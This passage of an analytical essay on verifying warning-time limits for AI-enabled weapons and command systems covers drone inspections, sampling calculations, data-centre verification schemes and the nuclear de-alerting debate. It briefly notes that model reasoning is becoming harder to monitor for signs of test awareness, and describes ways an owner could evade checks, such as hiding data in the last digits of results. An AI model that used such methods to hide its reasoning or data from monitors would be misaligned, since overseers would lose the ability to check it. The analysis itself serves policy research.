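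Inspectors might read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, but this method may be getting less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

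### Reloading software after the inspectors leave

Altmann argues that even a perfect inspection would not settle whether a state is complying with a ban on autonomous weapons that leaves remotely controlled ones legal. The two kinds can have the same airframe, camera and missile, and differ only in whether the software needs a human command before the weapon attacks. Inspectors cannot see this from outside, so they would have to examine the control software, which he expects armed forces to reject as much too intrusive.

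Even if a government allows the examination and the inspectors find no function for autonomous attack, its technicians can load a different version of the software soon after the inspectors leave. Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon could not attack autonomously. He proposes instead using secure records to check afterwards whether a human controlled each attack.

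Other specialists accept the central point. Scharre and Lamberth note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile. Mittelsteadt is more hopeful about inspections but says that, on their own, they offer certainty only in the very short term.

However, a warning-time limit requires less of inspectors than Altmann's ban. They have to show only that preparing a militarily significant number of drones to attack autonomously would take a known time, not that a drone could never do so. If software is all that disables the drones, his objection is decisive. It is much weaker if crews would also have to reinstall a missing processor in each drone and no other processor on board could run the new software. His argument therefore adds to the case for basing the delay on hardware, but it does not rule out a delay.

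### Opening only part of a system

Intrusiveness, which Altmann raises, is a separate problem, and Mittelsteadt had suggested a way to reduce it. A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapon release. Under his plan, the owner would open to inspectors only the subsystems that matter to the treaty, which he calls verification zones. The rest would stay closed as quarantine zones, and inspectors would assume that they contain AI.

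The inspectors would then trace where the weapon-release subsystem gets its commands. If an order to fire can come from a closed zone, they have to assume that AI could give it. If it can come only from an open zone that leads back to a human operator, the drone passes. They would not need to inspect the fuel system, or the operating system, which Mittelsteadt thinks states would be especially unwilling to show.

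The owner can separate the zones physically, by running no wire between them, or digitally, with a checkpoint, a program that every command to the weapon has to pass through. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but block an order to fire unless it came from the operator. Mittelsteadt expects the checkpoint's code to be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand.

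A checkpoint also seems well suited to the kind of proof that Claude wrote in 2026. Engineers might be able to prove that the checkpoint never passes an order to fire without the operator's authorisation, even if they could prove nothing about the AI on the other side of it. This is an inference from the two pieces of work, neither of which proposes it.

Existing drones are not built this way. Mittelsteadt admits that many subsystems are too closely connected to separate, that a checkpoint may slow the weapon down, and that greater openness raises the risk of hacking. He expects states to introduce the design gradually in new systems. He points out that in 2021 the United States was still working to meet its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than twenty years after joining.

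The checkpoint is software, so technicians could replace it after the visit. Mittelsteadt proposes ways to detect changes, including repeated hashes and a device that would periodically broadcast a new hash. Physical separation is harder to undo, because crews would have to rewire each drone before the AI could access the weapon. It is the more valuable part of his proposal for a warning-time limit, since rewiring takes time and the work increases with the size of the fleet.

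### Limiting features that inspectors can see

Another approach is to disregard the software. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that are easy to observe and difficult to change, such as a drone's size, weight, endurance or payload. States that feared swarms of small drones designed to kill people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles instead of only those with nuclear warheads, because this was easier to verify.

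Altmann agrees that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best option for verification. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and hard points (the places under the wings or body where weapons attach). But he considers such a ban unachievable, because around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024 and will not give them up soon.

A warning-time limit could use this method without the ban. The owner would keep its drones but store them without their weapon mountings. Inspectors could check by eye that the mountings were absent, and crews would need time to refit them. This is again an inference, and the arrangement has the same drawbacks as storing munitions separately.

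Scharre and Lamberth also mention fixing the permitted functions in hardware, for example in memory that nobody can rewrite or in a chip made for one task. To change what the drones do, mechanics would then have to replace the chip in each one, instead of doing the quick reload that worries Altmann. But the owner could no longer repair faults quickly, and the US Navy's 55 changes in 15 months in the Red Sea suggest that armed forces would be very reluctant to give up that ability.

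### Why the Oxford-led study rated weapons so low

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated how well states could verify various agreements on AI. It described the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. For rules on computing in data centres, its answer on verifiability changed from "no" to "yes" over the same five years. The ratings are approximate, deliberately pessimistic judgements. For example, the study assumes that a treaty might have to cover even very secret military uses of AI.

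To show that a drone complies with a rule on weapons, a state could demonstrate that the drone's AI has no access to certain functions, such as firing, or that the drone has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. Harack and colleagues consider both demonstrations technically possible but doubt that states would tolerate the inspections, because almost any detail of a weapon's design might help an enemy to counter it. The state would also have to repeat the demonstration in some way for every drone of the same class. Even then, it could evade the rule by having an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire. Harack and colleagues think the rule would still restrict the drone to places where it could stay in contact with that system, which jamming makes hard to guarantee.

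Checking the AI model is more difficult. The owner has to show that the model obeys the rules and that the drone contains that same model. The main obstacle to the second task is essentially the one Altmann describes, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. In their least speculative solution, technicians load the model by a process that both sides have verified. The drone encrypts the model with a key unique to its hardware, and inspectors record a hash-like fingerprint of the encrypted model. They can later check the drone, or even its wreckage, for the same fingerprint without seeing the model.

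According to the study, nobody was known to have built the hardware for this yet, and doing so might take several years of focused work, though that estimate is a guess. The study also discusses chips that would not run a model without a licence, and permanently pairing one model with one device. The pairing would make updates impossible, which the study describes as a major technical and political problem.

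The low rating does not apply to every kind of warning-time limit, because Harack and colleagues looked at rules about the AI inside a weapon and left out rules about the weapon's general hardware or where it is deployed. They therefore did not rate requirements to store drones without munitions or far from their units, which may well be easier to verify. Removing a drone's processor is closer to their idea of showing that a drone lacks computing power.

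Command systems may also be easier to verify than the rating for weapons suggests, since many of them can run in data centres. But the "yes" for data centres depends on installing new verification hardware and building a facility that both sides trust to run confidential checks. Even then, the checks would cover only the computers that inspectors know about, so they could miss a hidden copy elsewhere.

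### Neutrons from missiles, and nothing similar from models

Arms inspectors have distinguished between weapons that look alike before. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-20 missiles but let it keep its SS-25s, which were identical on the outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), experts developed a detector for the neutrons emitted by the warheads. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Inspectors could take the measurement without opening the missile or learning how its warheads worked.

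The method succeeded because the owner could not turn off the neutrons and experts on both sides could agree on what a reading meant. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. A permitted model and a forbidden one may be the same size, run on the same chip, and differ only in the numbers stored in memory. Even with full access to those numbers, inspectors could not settle which model they had. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that their methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

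Another of Mittelsteadt's proposals comes closest to a neutron detector. Running computers give off faint electromagnetic waves, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor attached to the drone would learn the pattern that the approved software produces and signal if it changed. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

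This sensor would reveal less than the INF detector, whose neutron readings showed which kind of missile was in the container. It would show only that the software no longer behaved as it had when inspectors approved it. Worn circuits, power lines and jamming equipment could also alter the pattern. The method works only while the computer is running, so it would reveal nothing about a disabled drone switched off in a warehouse.

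### How many drones to inspect

Since inspectors cannot examine every drone, they have to rely on a random sample. Suppose a state has declared 1,000 disabled drones and has secretly restored 50 of them. If inspectors choose *n* drones at random, the chance that they miss all 50 is

**(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × … × ((951 − *n*) ÷ (1,001 − *n*))**

Each fraction is the chance that the next drone inspectors choose is still disabled, given that all the earlier ones were. The product falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 57, so 57 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one restored drone.

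The number depends heavily on how many restored drones the inspectors need to be able to detect, as these illustrative figures show.

| Declared drones | Secretly restored | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 11 |

Negotiators therefore need to agree on how many restored systems would be militarily significant before deciding how many inspections to ask for. If only a force of 500 restored drones would matter, 11 inspections of a 2,000-drone fleet are enough. If a single restored system would matter, as it might with a command system, sampling saves almost no work.

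These figures hold only if the inspectors, not the owner, choose the drones and recognise every restored drone they examine. If they recognised only four in five, they would need a little over 70 inspections instead of 57. The restored drones must also be among the 1,000 on the list, because inspectors cannot select a drone they do not know about.

The most serious weakness is that inspectors can find the 50 restored drones only if the owner restores them before the visit. If the owner waits until the inspectors leave, even examining all 1,000 drones would find none restored. In the earlier example, 20 crews could restore 100 drones a day, so 50 would take half a day. An owner that restored its drones early could also take the parts out again before the inspectors came, if it had a day's notice.

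Unannounced visits would make reactivation riskier for the owner, especially if it is slow. Suppose inspectors come on one random day in every 30. If the owner needs 20 days to restore a useful force, the visit has about a two-in-three chance of falling during the work. If the owner needs only half a day, the chance is about 1 in 30, and inspectors who sample 57 drones would catch it at most 3 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have to come every day to raise that to 95 per cent with visits alone.

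## Detecting a return to readiness in time

Inspectors who visit once a month will usually miss a reactivation that takes half a day. Sensors that stay at the site and report between visits would reveal it sooner, and so might other evidence, such as munitions convoys or a sudden change in training. How much warning any of these gives depends on how long the reactivation takes.

### Visits and continuous monitoring

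If inspectors visit at fixed intervals, detection can take as long as the full interval, because an owner that plans to cheat will start just after the inspectors leave. It can take longer if the inspectors examine only a sample and miss the restored drones on the next visit.

With continuous monitoring, the detection delay is the time a signal takes to arrive plus the time analysts need to rule out a false alarm. This check counts as part of detection rather than assessment because, until analysts finish it, the monitoring side knows only that a sensor has gone off.

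The table compares monthly visits with sensors that report within an hour and whose alarms take a day to check. The figures are illustrative.

| Reactivation time | Warning time with monthly visits, worst case | Warning time with sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | None |
| 1 week | None | About 6 days |
| 3 months | 60 days | About 89 days |

In the earlier example, the other side needed 17 days to assess the evidence and prepare its defences. Only the three-month delay leaves that much time, and it does so with either kind of monitoring, even if visits are 72 days apart. A state that expects its rival to admit inspectors only occasionally should therefore ask for a delay of months.

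A one-week delay helps only a state that can act quickly. If it needed one day to assess the evidence and four to prepare its defences, it would have two days to detect the return to readiness. Sensors would leave it a day to spare, while without them it would need visits less than two days apart. With a one-hour delay, even an instant alarm would give it only an hour, so it would have to keep its defences permanently ready, as it would without any agreement.

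Unannounced visits only slightly improve the odds of catching a fast reactivation in time. If inspectors have a 1-in-30 chance of arriving on any given day, their chance of catching the one-week reactivation in time is about 1 in 15, even if the other side needs only five days to assess and respond. For the three-month reactivation and the slower, 17-day response, the chance is about nine in ten. Regular monthly visits work better in that case because one is certain to fall early enough.

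False alarms are unlikely to hide the rapid restoration of a large drone fleet. Suppose each of 2,000 disabled drones has a sensor that goes off by mistake about once in 1,000 days, so analysts see about two false alarms a day. If 20 crews start restoring 100 drones a day, the daily total rises to about 102, and analysts would notice in less than a day. An owner could hide the work among the false alarms by restoring only two drones a day, but restoring 500 would then take 250 days. Command systems are harder to monitor because there may be only one alarm from one headquarters, and a technician replacing a broken fan could have caused it. Someone may therefore have to inspect the site.

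The owner could also set off alarms deliberately until the other side stopped taking them seriously. Or it could cut the power and blame a storm, so an agreement would have to treat a sensor that stops reporting as an alarm.

### Signs of physical work

Sensors can report at once, whereas a broken seal goes unnoticed until the next inspection. For data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest ordinary and infrared cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors. They argue that these can detect tampering without revealing what the computers are calculating.

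The same equipment could watch a drone depot, but Harack and colleagues warn that sensors at military sites could reveal their own location. If a sensor records the exact time of a loud noise, a rival that also heard the noise could use the difference in timing to work out where the sensor is. This hardly matters at a depot at a declared location, but it matters more for drones that the owner has dispersed so that an enemy cannot bomb them together. Sensors near dispersed drones might have to send only a simple alarm, without recordings.

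If crews have removed a part from each of 2,000 drones, it may be easier to watch the store that holds the parts than the drones themselves. Small processors would fit in a few vans, which would look like ordinary traffic from above. Munitions are harder to hide, because if each weighs 50 kilograms, 2,000 of them weigh 100 tonnes and need several lorries. Cameras at the gate would probably detect the lorries before a satellite did, because a satellite may not be overhead. Neither would help if the owner had secretly kept spares next to the drones.

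Satellite images are therefore best used to check other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats them as a less robust supplement to its main methods for monitoring large-scale AI computing.

Training is a slower and more ambiguous sign. Gubrud and Altmann argued in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. Their argument is more convincing for a new weapon than for a disabled one, because the owner has already tested the disabled one. Crews returning to a disabled system may need only a refresher course, which they could take on simulators.

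Altmann later described two signs that software might be choosing targets in combat: reactions that seem too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control. He meant these as grounds for investigating an attack. Observers at military exercises could look for the same signs before a war, although a careful owner would not show them.

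### Signs of a software change

Most of these signs disappear if the drones are complete and only their software is locked. No parts have to move, the munitions may already be in place, and the owner needs no mechanics. Door sensors still help if the drones are switched off and disconnected, because someone has to go in and switch them on. In the earlier example, that work took up to a day.

A software change also involves fewer people who might reveal it. Suppose 100 people take part in refitting the drones but only five in unlocking their software, and each has a 1 per cent chance of alerting the other side in time. The chance of a tip-off is then 63 per cent for the refit and 5 per cent for the unlock. These figures are invented, but Baker and colleagues also think the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

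Spies and intercepted messages can reveal a software change as well as a physical one. They might also reveal the decision before any work starts, which no sensor at a depot can do. But a state cannot count on intercepting the right order, and Baker and colleagues point out that evidence from national intelligence is harder for outsiders to check.

The other surviving signal is the record of what software the owner sends to its drones. Harack and colleagues describe a control that could apply here. The owner declares that a computer system will communicate only in a fixed pattern, for example at set times and with a particular encryption key. The other side then attaches a simple device, which both sides have examined, to check that the system keeps to that pattern. Such a device, attached to a server that updates drones, could report an unlocking message immediately.

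The owner would also have to show that it had no second server, which Harack and colleagues regard as the central difficulty with such controls. Even then, technicians could bypass the server by carrying the software to the drones on laptops. If the fleet can be ready within an hour of the message, even a perfect record comes too late to be useful.

### Monitoring the development of new systems

Fielding a new system takes more steps than reactivating an old one, so outsiders have more to watch. If monitors notice an early step, the time needed for the remaining steps adds to the warning time.

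Daley's hypothetical deal between the United States and China starts with training runs. Each side would declare in advance any run that used more than an agreed amount of computing on specified chips. An undeclared or unmonitored run of that size would be a violation. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access if the two did not match. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capability because both countries could continue developing AI.

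Daley defends training as a signal because a large run needs so many chips and so much electricity and coordination that it can produce evidence before the model is complete. Suppose a run takes 90 days and monitors identify it after 10. If adapting, testing and fielding the model take another 106 days, as in the earlier example, the other side has 186 days of warning. If monitors identify the run only when it ends, the warning falls to 106 days. Daley therefore wants the chips to report during training, and he wants a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

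The secretariat would also need to know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow and a covert data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors could begin with existing methods, counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to confirm that none leave. Information about electricity supplies could help expose undeclared sites, according to Harack and colleagues, but it does not reliably show what the computers are doing.

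Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest a form of accounting in which a data centre records its work and shows that too little computing time remains for a forbidden run. If a state had 100,000 chips, they would provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of those hours, the remainder would be equivalent to 5,000 chips working all month.

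That may be too large a gap. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips, at different sites, might together carry out a large training run. One method they find promising is to restrict data flow between small groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could still run a finished model and send out text, but it could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently.

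### The Oxford study's data-centre scheme

Harack and colleagues propose a more detailed check that uses two data centres. The owner does its normal work in one, and the other, on neutral territory, tests whether that work was allowed. Both sides first inspect the hardware in each centre. Afterwards, sensors monitor the equipment and entrances, and inspectors return at random times, when the owner wants to change the hardware, or when the other side demands a visit.

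While the owner trains or runs a model, the hardware produces hashes of the code, the data and the results. This could be done by security features in the AI chips or by separate equipment that records the traffic between machines. The other side receives only the hashes. Later, the owner supplies the original data to the neutral centre, whose computers check that the data match the hashes and then run the agreed tests. Both governments see the results without seeing each other's secrets.

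The detection delay in this scheme is partly a political choice. The other side wants the tests done soon after the work, while the owner may want to wait until the data are less sensitive. If the parties agreed to wait six months, they could still confirm a forbidden training run, but the resulting model might have been in use for most of that time.

Harack and colleagues also describe an arrangement that could prevent this. As a model leaves the protected hardware, a device encrypts it with keys from both sides, and the owner cannot use it until the tests are finished and the other side has released its key. For a limit on fielding, the parties could agree that the other side will hold its key for a fixed number of days. This use is an inference from the study, but it would add a delay that the owner could not cancel by itself, which a software waiting period otherwise lacks.

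The method would work only for new models that had never existed outside the protected hardware. An owner with an unencrypted copy of an older model could ignore the key, and a determined owner could leave the agreement and train the model again elsewhere. An owner might also smuggle data out by hiding it in ordinary results, such as in the last digits of numbers. Harack and colleagues knew of no system that met their full standard. They estimated that an emergency programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system covering more computing would take one to three years of intense work.

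### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that no single method has to be perfect. Three depend on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider the layers largely independent and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

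The three layers that depend on people may be less independent than this suggests, because a small, loyal team could weaken all of them by keeping quiet. They are also the layers that states could use soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to evade the equipment until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

The layers also differ in when they would give warning. A device on the network could reveal a discrepancy during a training run. A whistleblower might come forward in the first week or after the model is in service, so a treaty cannot assign a fixed detection delay to whistleblowing.

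### What training runs do not reveal

All these methods suit large, general-purpose models better than the software in a small drone. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. For illustration, a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage might need eight chips for a week, or 1,344 chip-hours. That is less than 0.002 per cent of the month's computing in the state with 100,000 chips, so inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of the total and still miss it. The developer might not even need registered chips, because the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones, according to Harack and colleagues.

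Large training runs are more relevant to command systems, which may use general-purpose language models. A rival would learn from a declared run that a more capable model was coming, but not whether an army planned to use it for targeting, because the training can be the same for a bank as for a military headquarters. To find that out, the rival would have to monitor the later work of adapting the model and connecting it to military systems, which needs far less computing.

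The amount of computing used to train a model is also becoming a poorer guide to what it can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. Outsiders had generally assumed much higher figures. Recent progress has come more from better algorithms than from more computing.

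Better algorithms gradually undermine any fixed computing threshold. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after two years a state could train a model as capable as today's threshold model with a ninth of the computing, and would not have to declare it.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ calculations as the threshold for regulating large developers since June 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the advice easier to trust. But a lower threshold would mean more training runs to monitor, and it would still be far too high to cover a small targeting model.

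Monitors would also have to follow a model after its initial training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The three were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. Kaplan attributes the difference to later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. According to Daley, giving a model more computing time to reason while it is in use can also add capabilities, without any new training run.

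According to Faisal, Kaplan's answer is to measure capability more directly and place outside auditors in the laboratories. Evidence can be hard to interpret even with such access, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it even though they were cooperating. Two rival governments would probably take longer to interpret such evidence, leaving less time for a response.

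A waiting period might be easier to audit. Faisal also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This is a civilian counterpart to a limit on fielding, and auditors could check it by recording when training ended and when researchers first used the model.

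### Gubrud and Altmann's records of attacks

Gubrud and Altmann approached the problem from the other end. Because inspectors cannot rule out autonomous attack in advance, they proposed the secure records that Altmann still recommends for checking each attack afterwards. With the details that he added in 2024, the scheme works as follows:

1. The owner registers its remotely controlled weapons with an international treaty body. Sealed recording devices go into each weapon and each operator's console. Gubrud and Altmann call these glass boxes, because both their hardware and their software are open to inspection.
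2. When an operator attacks a target, the console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and commander. The state keeps this record.
3. The glass box in the console computes a hash of the record and adds the time of the command. The console sends both to the weapon immediately after the attack.
4. The glass box in the weapon stores them with the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The command must have come before the shot, and the presence of the console's hash shows that the two were in contact.
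5. The treaty body collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link.
6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the treaty body asks for the original records of some attacks. It may choose them at random or because someone has raised a suspicion, and it checks each record against its hash.

A drone that destroys itself in the attack cannot be inspected afterwards, so it would send its data to the control station beforehand. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

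The scheme provides fairly strong evidence that a record is genuine and that the console was in contact with the weapon, but weaker evidence of who made the decision. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and an operator might approve whatever the software suggests. An unregistered weapon would leave no record, although investigators who recovered its wreckage would have good reason to ask why.

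None of this gives warning that a weapon is ready, because the record begins with the attack. Crews can restore a drone, arm it and leave it on a runway for a month without creating a hash. If an owner restores its drones in 20 days, attacks on day 25 and hands over the records 180 days later, the treaty body could not establish until day 205 that software chose the targets. Harack and colleagues suggest that weapons could transmit their hashes in daily or weekly batches, but this would only confirm sooner that an attack had happened. They think that checks made even years later might deter some misuse. Such deterrence would support a rule about how states use their weapons, but not one about how quickly they can make them ready.

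The same equipment could come closer to giving warning if it also recorded every time a drone started up or loaded a model, and reported once a day. Neither paper proposes this. If refitting the fleet took 20 days and crews tested the first drones on the first day, the other side would have about 19 days of warning, two more than it needs in the earlier example. After a software unlock, the daily report would probably arrive after the whole fleet was ready.

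## Rules for what happens when one side reactivates

A government that learns in time that its rival is restoring disabled weapons must still decide how to respond, and the obvious choice is to restore its own. Opponents of de-alerting see this as one of the policy's main dangers, because once both sides have started, each has a reason to finish first.

### The re-alerting race

Suppose two states have taken their nuclear weapons off alert and a crisis begins. Neither wants to be unprepared, so one starts putting its weapons back on alert, and the other notices and hurries to do the same. Whichever finishes first can attack before the other's weapons are able to fire back. It knows it will lose this chance once the other side catches up, so it may strike even if neither government wanted a war when the crisis began.

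*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) traces this argument to the outbreak of the First World War. Germany's war plan required it to win victories before the larger Russian army finished mobilising. Once any power mobilised, the others had strong reasons to follow, and Germany had a strong reason to attack immediately.

Opponents also expect a de-alerting agreement to start a competition to find faster ways of re-alerting, and to tempt each side to keep a few weapons secretly ready. Better monitoring would not remove the danger, because a side that can see the other clearly will join the competition sooner, and one that cannot will suspect cheating and have more reason to cheat itself. In Ford's worst case, both sides keep hidden weapons ready and each believes that the other has none. One then attacks, expecting no immediate reply, and the other retaliates immediately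 with its hidden weapons.

The Obama administration relied on the core of this reasoning when its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review left alert levels unchanged.

Britain had reached a similar conclusion in 1998, when it considered ending its continuous submarine patrols and storing the missiles' warheads ashore. Its *Strategic Defence Review* kept one submarine at sea at all times, partly to avoid misunderstanding or escalation if a submarine had to sail during a crisis. Cerniello's *Britain Releases Defense Review Calling for a 'Minimum Deterrent'* quotes another objection, that removing the warheads "would also add a new vulnerability to our deterrent posture". That vulnerability mattered more because Britain had just given up its last nuclear bombs and had only the submarines left. The review also warned that a government without warheads on its missiles might have to make "earlier and hastier"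 decisions.

Yet the same review lengthened the submarine's notice to fire from minutes to days. The two decisions are consistent if Britain feared a race to reactivate. A rival may see a submarine leave port, but it cannot see a crew at sea shortening its notice to fire. Britain accepted only the delay that it could reverse unseen, which is awkward for arms control because arms control needs delays that others can check.

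Russian opponents of de-alerting made the same argument at the EastWest Institute's 2009 meeting, and added that an adversary might use sabotage to slow the other side's recovery. They called giving both sides equal recovery times and verifying them "almost an insoluble task."

### The reply and its numbers

Kristensen and McKinzie call the argument that de-alerting could lead to a dangerous race to re-alert a "straw man". They point out that the United States and Russia already plan to raise the readiness of their forces in a crisis. The United States would send more submarines to sea, arm its bombers and disperse them to other bases, and could add reserve warheads to its missiles. Russia could easily mistake this for preparation for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces that were already on alert took many of the same steps. Kristensen and McKinzie argue that if a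 race would be dangerous after de-alerting, it is just as dangerous now, and that a race that takes three months is much better than one that takes three hours.

Kristensen and McKinzie's answer is only partial, because the slower side in a race today has ready weapons from the start and so loses less by finishing second. They also need to show that the loser of a race between de-alerted forces could still retaliate.

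Researchers considered a case in which all the American and Russian strategic forces of 2012 were off alert and one side secretly restored enough missiles to fire two warheads at each of the other's silos. They estimated that about 88 American warheads on silo-based missiles would survive a Russian attack, and about 37 Russian ones would survive an American attack. Using a Pentagon computer model, they calculated that 37 Russian warheads of 300 kilotons each, aimed at American cities, could cause more than 115 million casualties. They concluded that such a surprise attack would be suicidal.

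Their simpler example gives each side ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. The attacker fires two missiles, which puts two warheads on each of the other side's silos and leaves it with 80 in reserve. If the chance of destroying each silo is 95 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one missile survives is therefore

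**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40**

That one missile could hit ten cities.

The most important assumption in both calculations is that a few survivors are enough to deter. In peacetime, hardly any government would accept a 40 per cent chance of losing ten cities. But a government that expects the other side to strike within hours will compare that risk with the risk of waiting. Ford cites Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Its leaders understood the danger but believed the alternative was certain defeat by economic strangulation.

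The 40 per cent figure also depends on the other assumptions. If the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo, the chance of a survivor would fall to about 10 per cent. The formula treats the ten attacks as independent. If the strike instead destroyed either every silo or none, the chance would be only 5 per cent. Any surviving missiles would be off alert, so crews would have to ready them after a nuclear attack, and someone would have to be alive and able to send the order.

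But the estimates of 88 and 37 leave out submarines and mobile missiles, which would add to the survivors if they had left their bases. A 2012 Pentagon report to Congress concluded that even a much larger Russian force could not prevent American retaliation, mainly because of the submarines at sea. The reply is therefore convincing for two states with large and varied arsenals, but much less so for a state that keeps a few weapons in known places.

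Neither supporters nor critics of de-alerting can point to a real test of it. Cuts in alert levels since 1991 did not bring the instability that critics predicted, but Ford points out that most of them involved weapons their owners no longer needed, while a core of ready forces remained. Kristensen and McKinzie found that almost none of the studies they reviewed analysed how a re-alerting crisis would unfold.

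### Why Karas wanted a plan for re-alerting

Karas thought a delay could either calm a crisis or make it worse. He imagined two gunslingers who quarrel over a game of poker. If they are wearing their guns, each has to be ready to draw first. If they have left the guns with the barman, they can still fetch them and fight outside, but on the way they have time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for.

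The delay can also encourage conventional war. A government may think it safer to start one when nuclear war is further off, or may try to seize territory before its rival's nuclear threats become credible again. Karas concluded that the outcome depends on the details, especially how the two sides return to readiness.

This is why he wanted any plan for de-alerting to include a plan for re-alerting. A government may legitimately restore its de-alerted missiles. If an agreement has no procedure for this, the first government to restore its missiles in a crisis will look like a violator, and its rival will have to guess how far it means to go.

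Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, observes that supporters and opponents of de-alerting both want leaders to have more time in a crisis. Supporters worry about the minutes after a warning of attack, while opponents worry about the days or weeks before it, when leaders may feel that they have to start re-alerting. A warning-time limit on AI-enabled systems applies to that earlier period, so the opponents' argument deserves particular attention.

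### Testing both arguments on AI-enabled systems

No agreement has disabled AI-enabled military systems, so nobody has seen states race to restore them. The rest of this section is inference from the nuclear debate.

The assumption that a few survivors are enough to deter does not hold for drones. Thirty-seven attack drones could carry out only a minor raid, while the same number of nuclear warheads could devastate a country. Suppose a state keeps 2,000 disabled drones in ten depots, 200 in each, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each depot. The chance that at least one depot survives is again 40 per cent. But if it takes 500 drones to deter an attack, at least three depots must survive, and the chance of that is about 1 per cent.

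The responding state therefore has to rely on other forces. Between nuclear-armed states, nuclear weapons may still deter an attack that threatens a country's survival, but perhaps not the quick seizure of an island. States without nuclear weapons would depend on crewed aircraft, artillery and other conventional weapons. If a state's other forces cannot hold off the rival's drones until its own drones are ready, the race argument applies almost in full.

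An attacker gains less from bombing a headquarters that runs a command system than from bombing a depot full of drones, because a copy of the system elsewhere may take over. But the side that restores its own command system first can still plan attacks faster for a while.

The point about existing forces applies better here. Armies mobilise in crises with or without a treaty, and a rival can misread that too. But without an agreement, the AI-enabled systems would already be ready, so neither side would have to race to restore them. An agreement therefore reduces the danger of a sudden attack but makes a race to reactivate possible.

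Reactivation in hours makes the race shorter but not necessarily safer. What matters to the side that starts second is how long it has to face a ready force without having one of its own:

**exposed time = detection delay + assessment time + own reactivation time − rival's reactivation time**

If both sides need the same time to reactivate, the last two terms cancel. Suppose one side needs a day to notice and three days to decide, as in the earlier examples. It is exposed for four days whether reactivation takes an hour or three months. But if reactivation takes three months, it learns of the danger long before the rival is ready, whereas if it takes an hour, it may notice nothing until the rival attacks.

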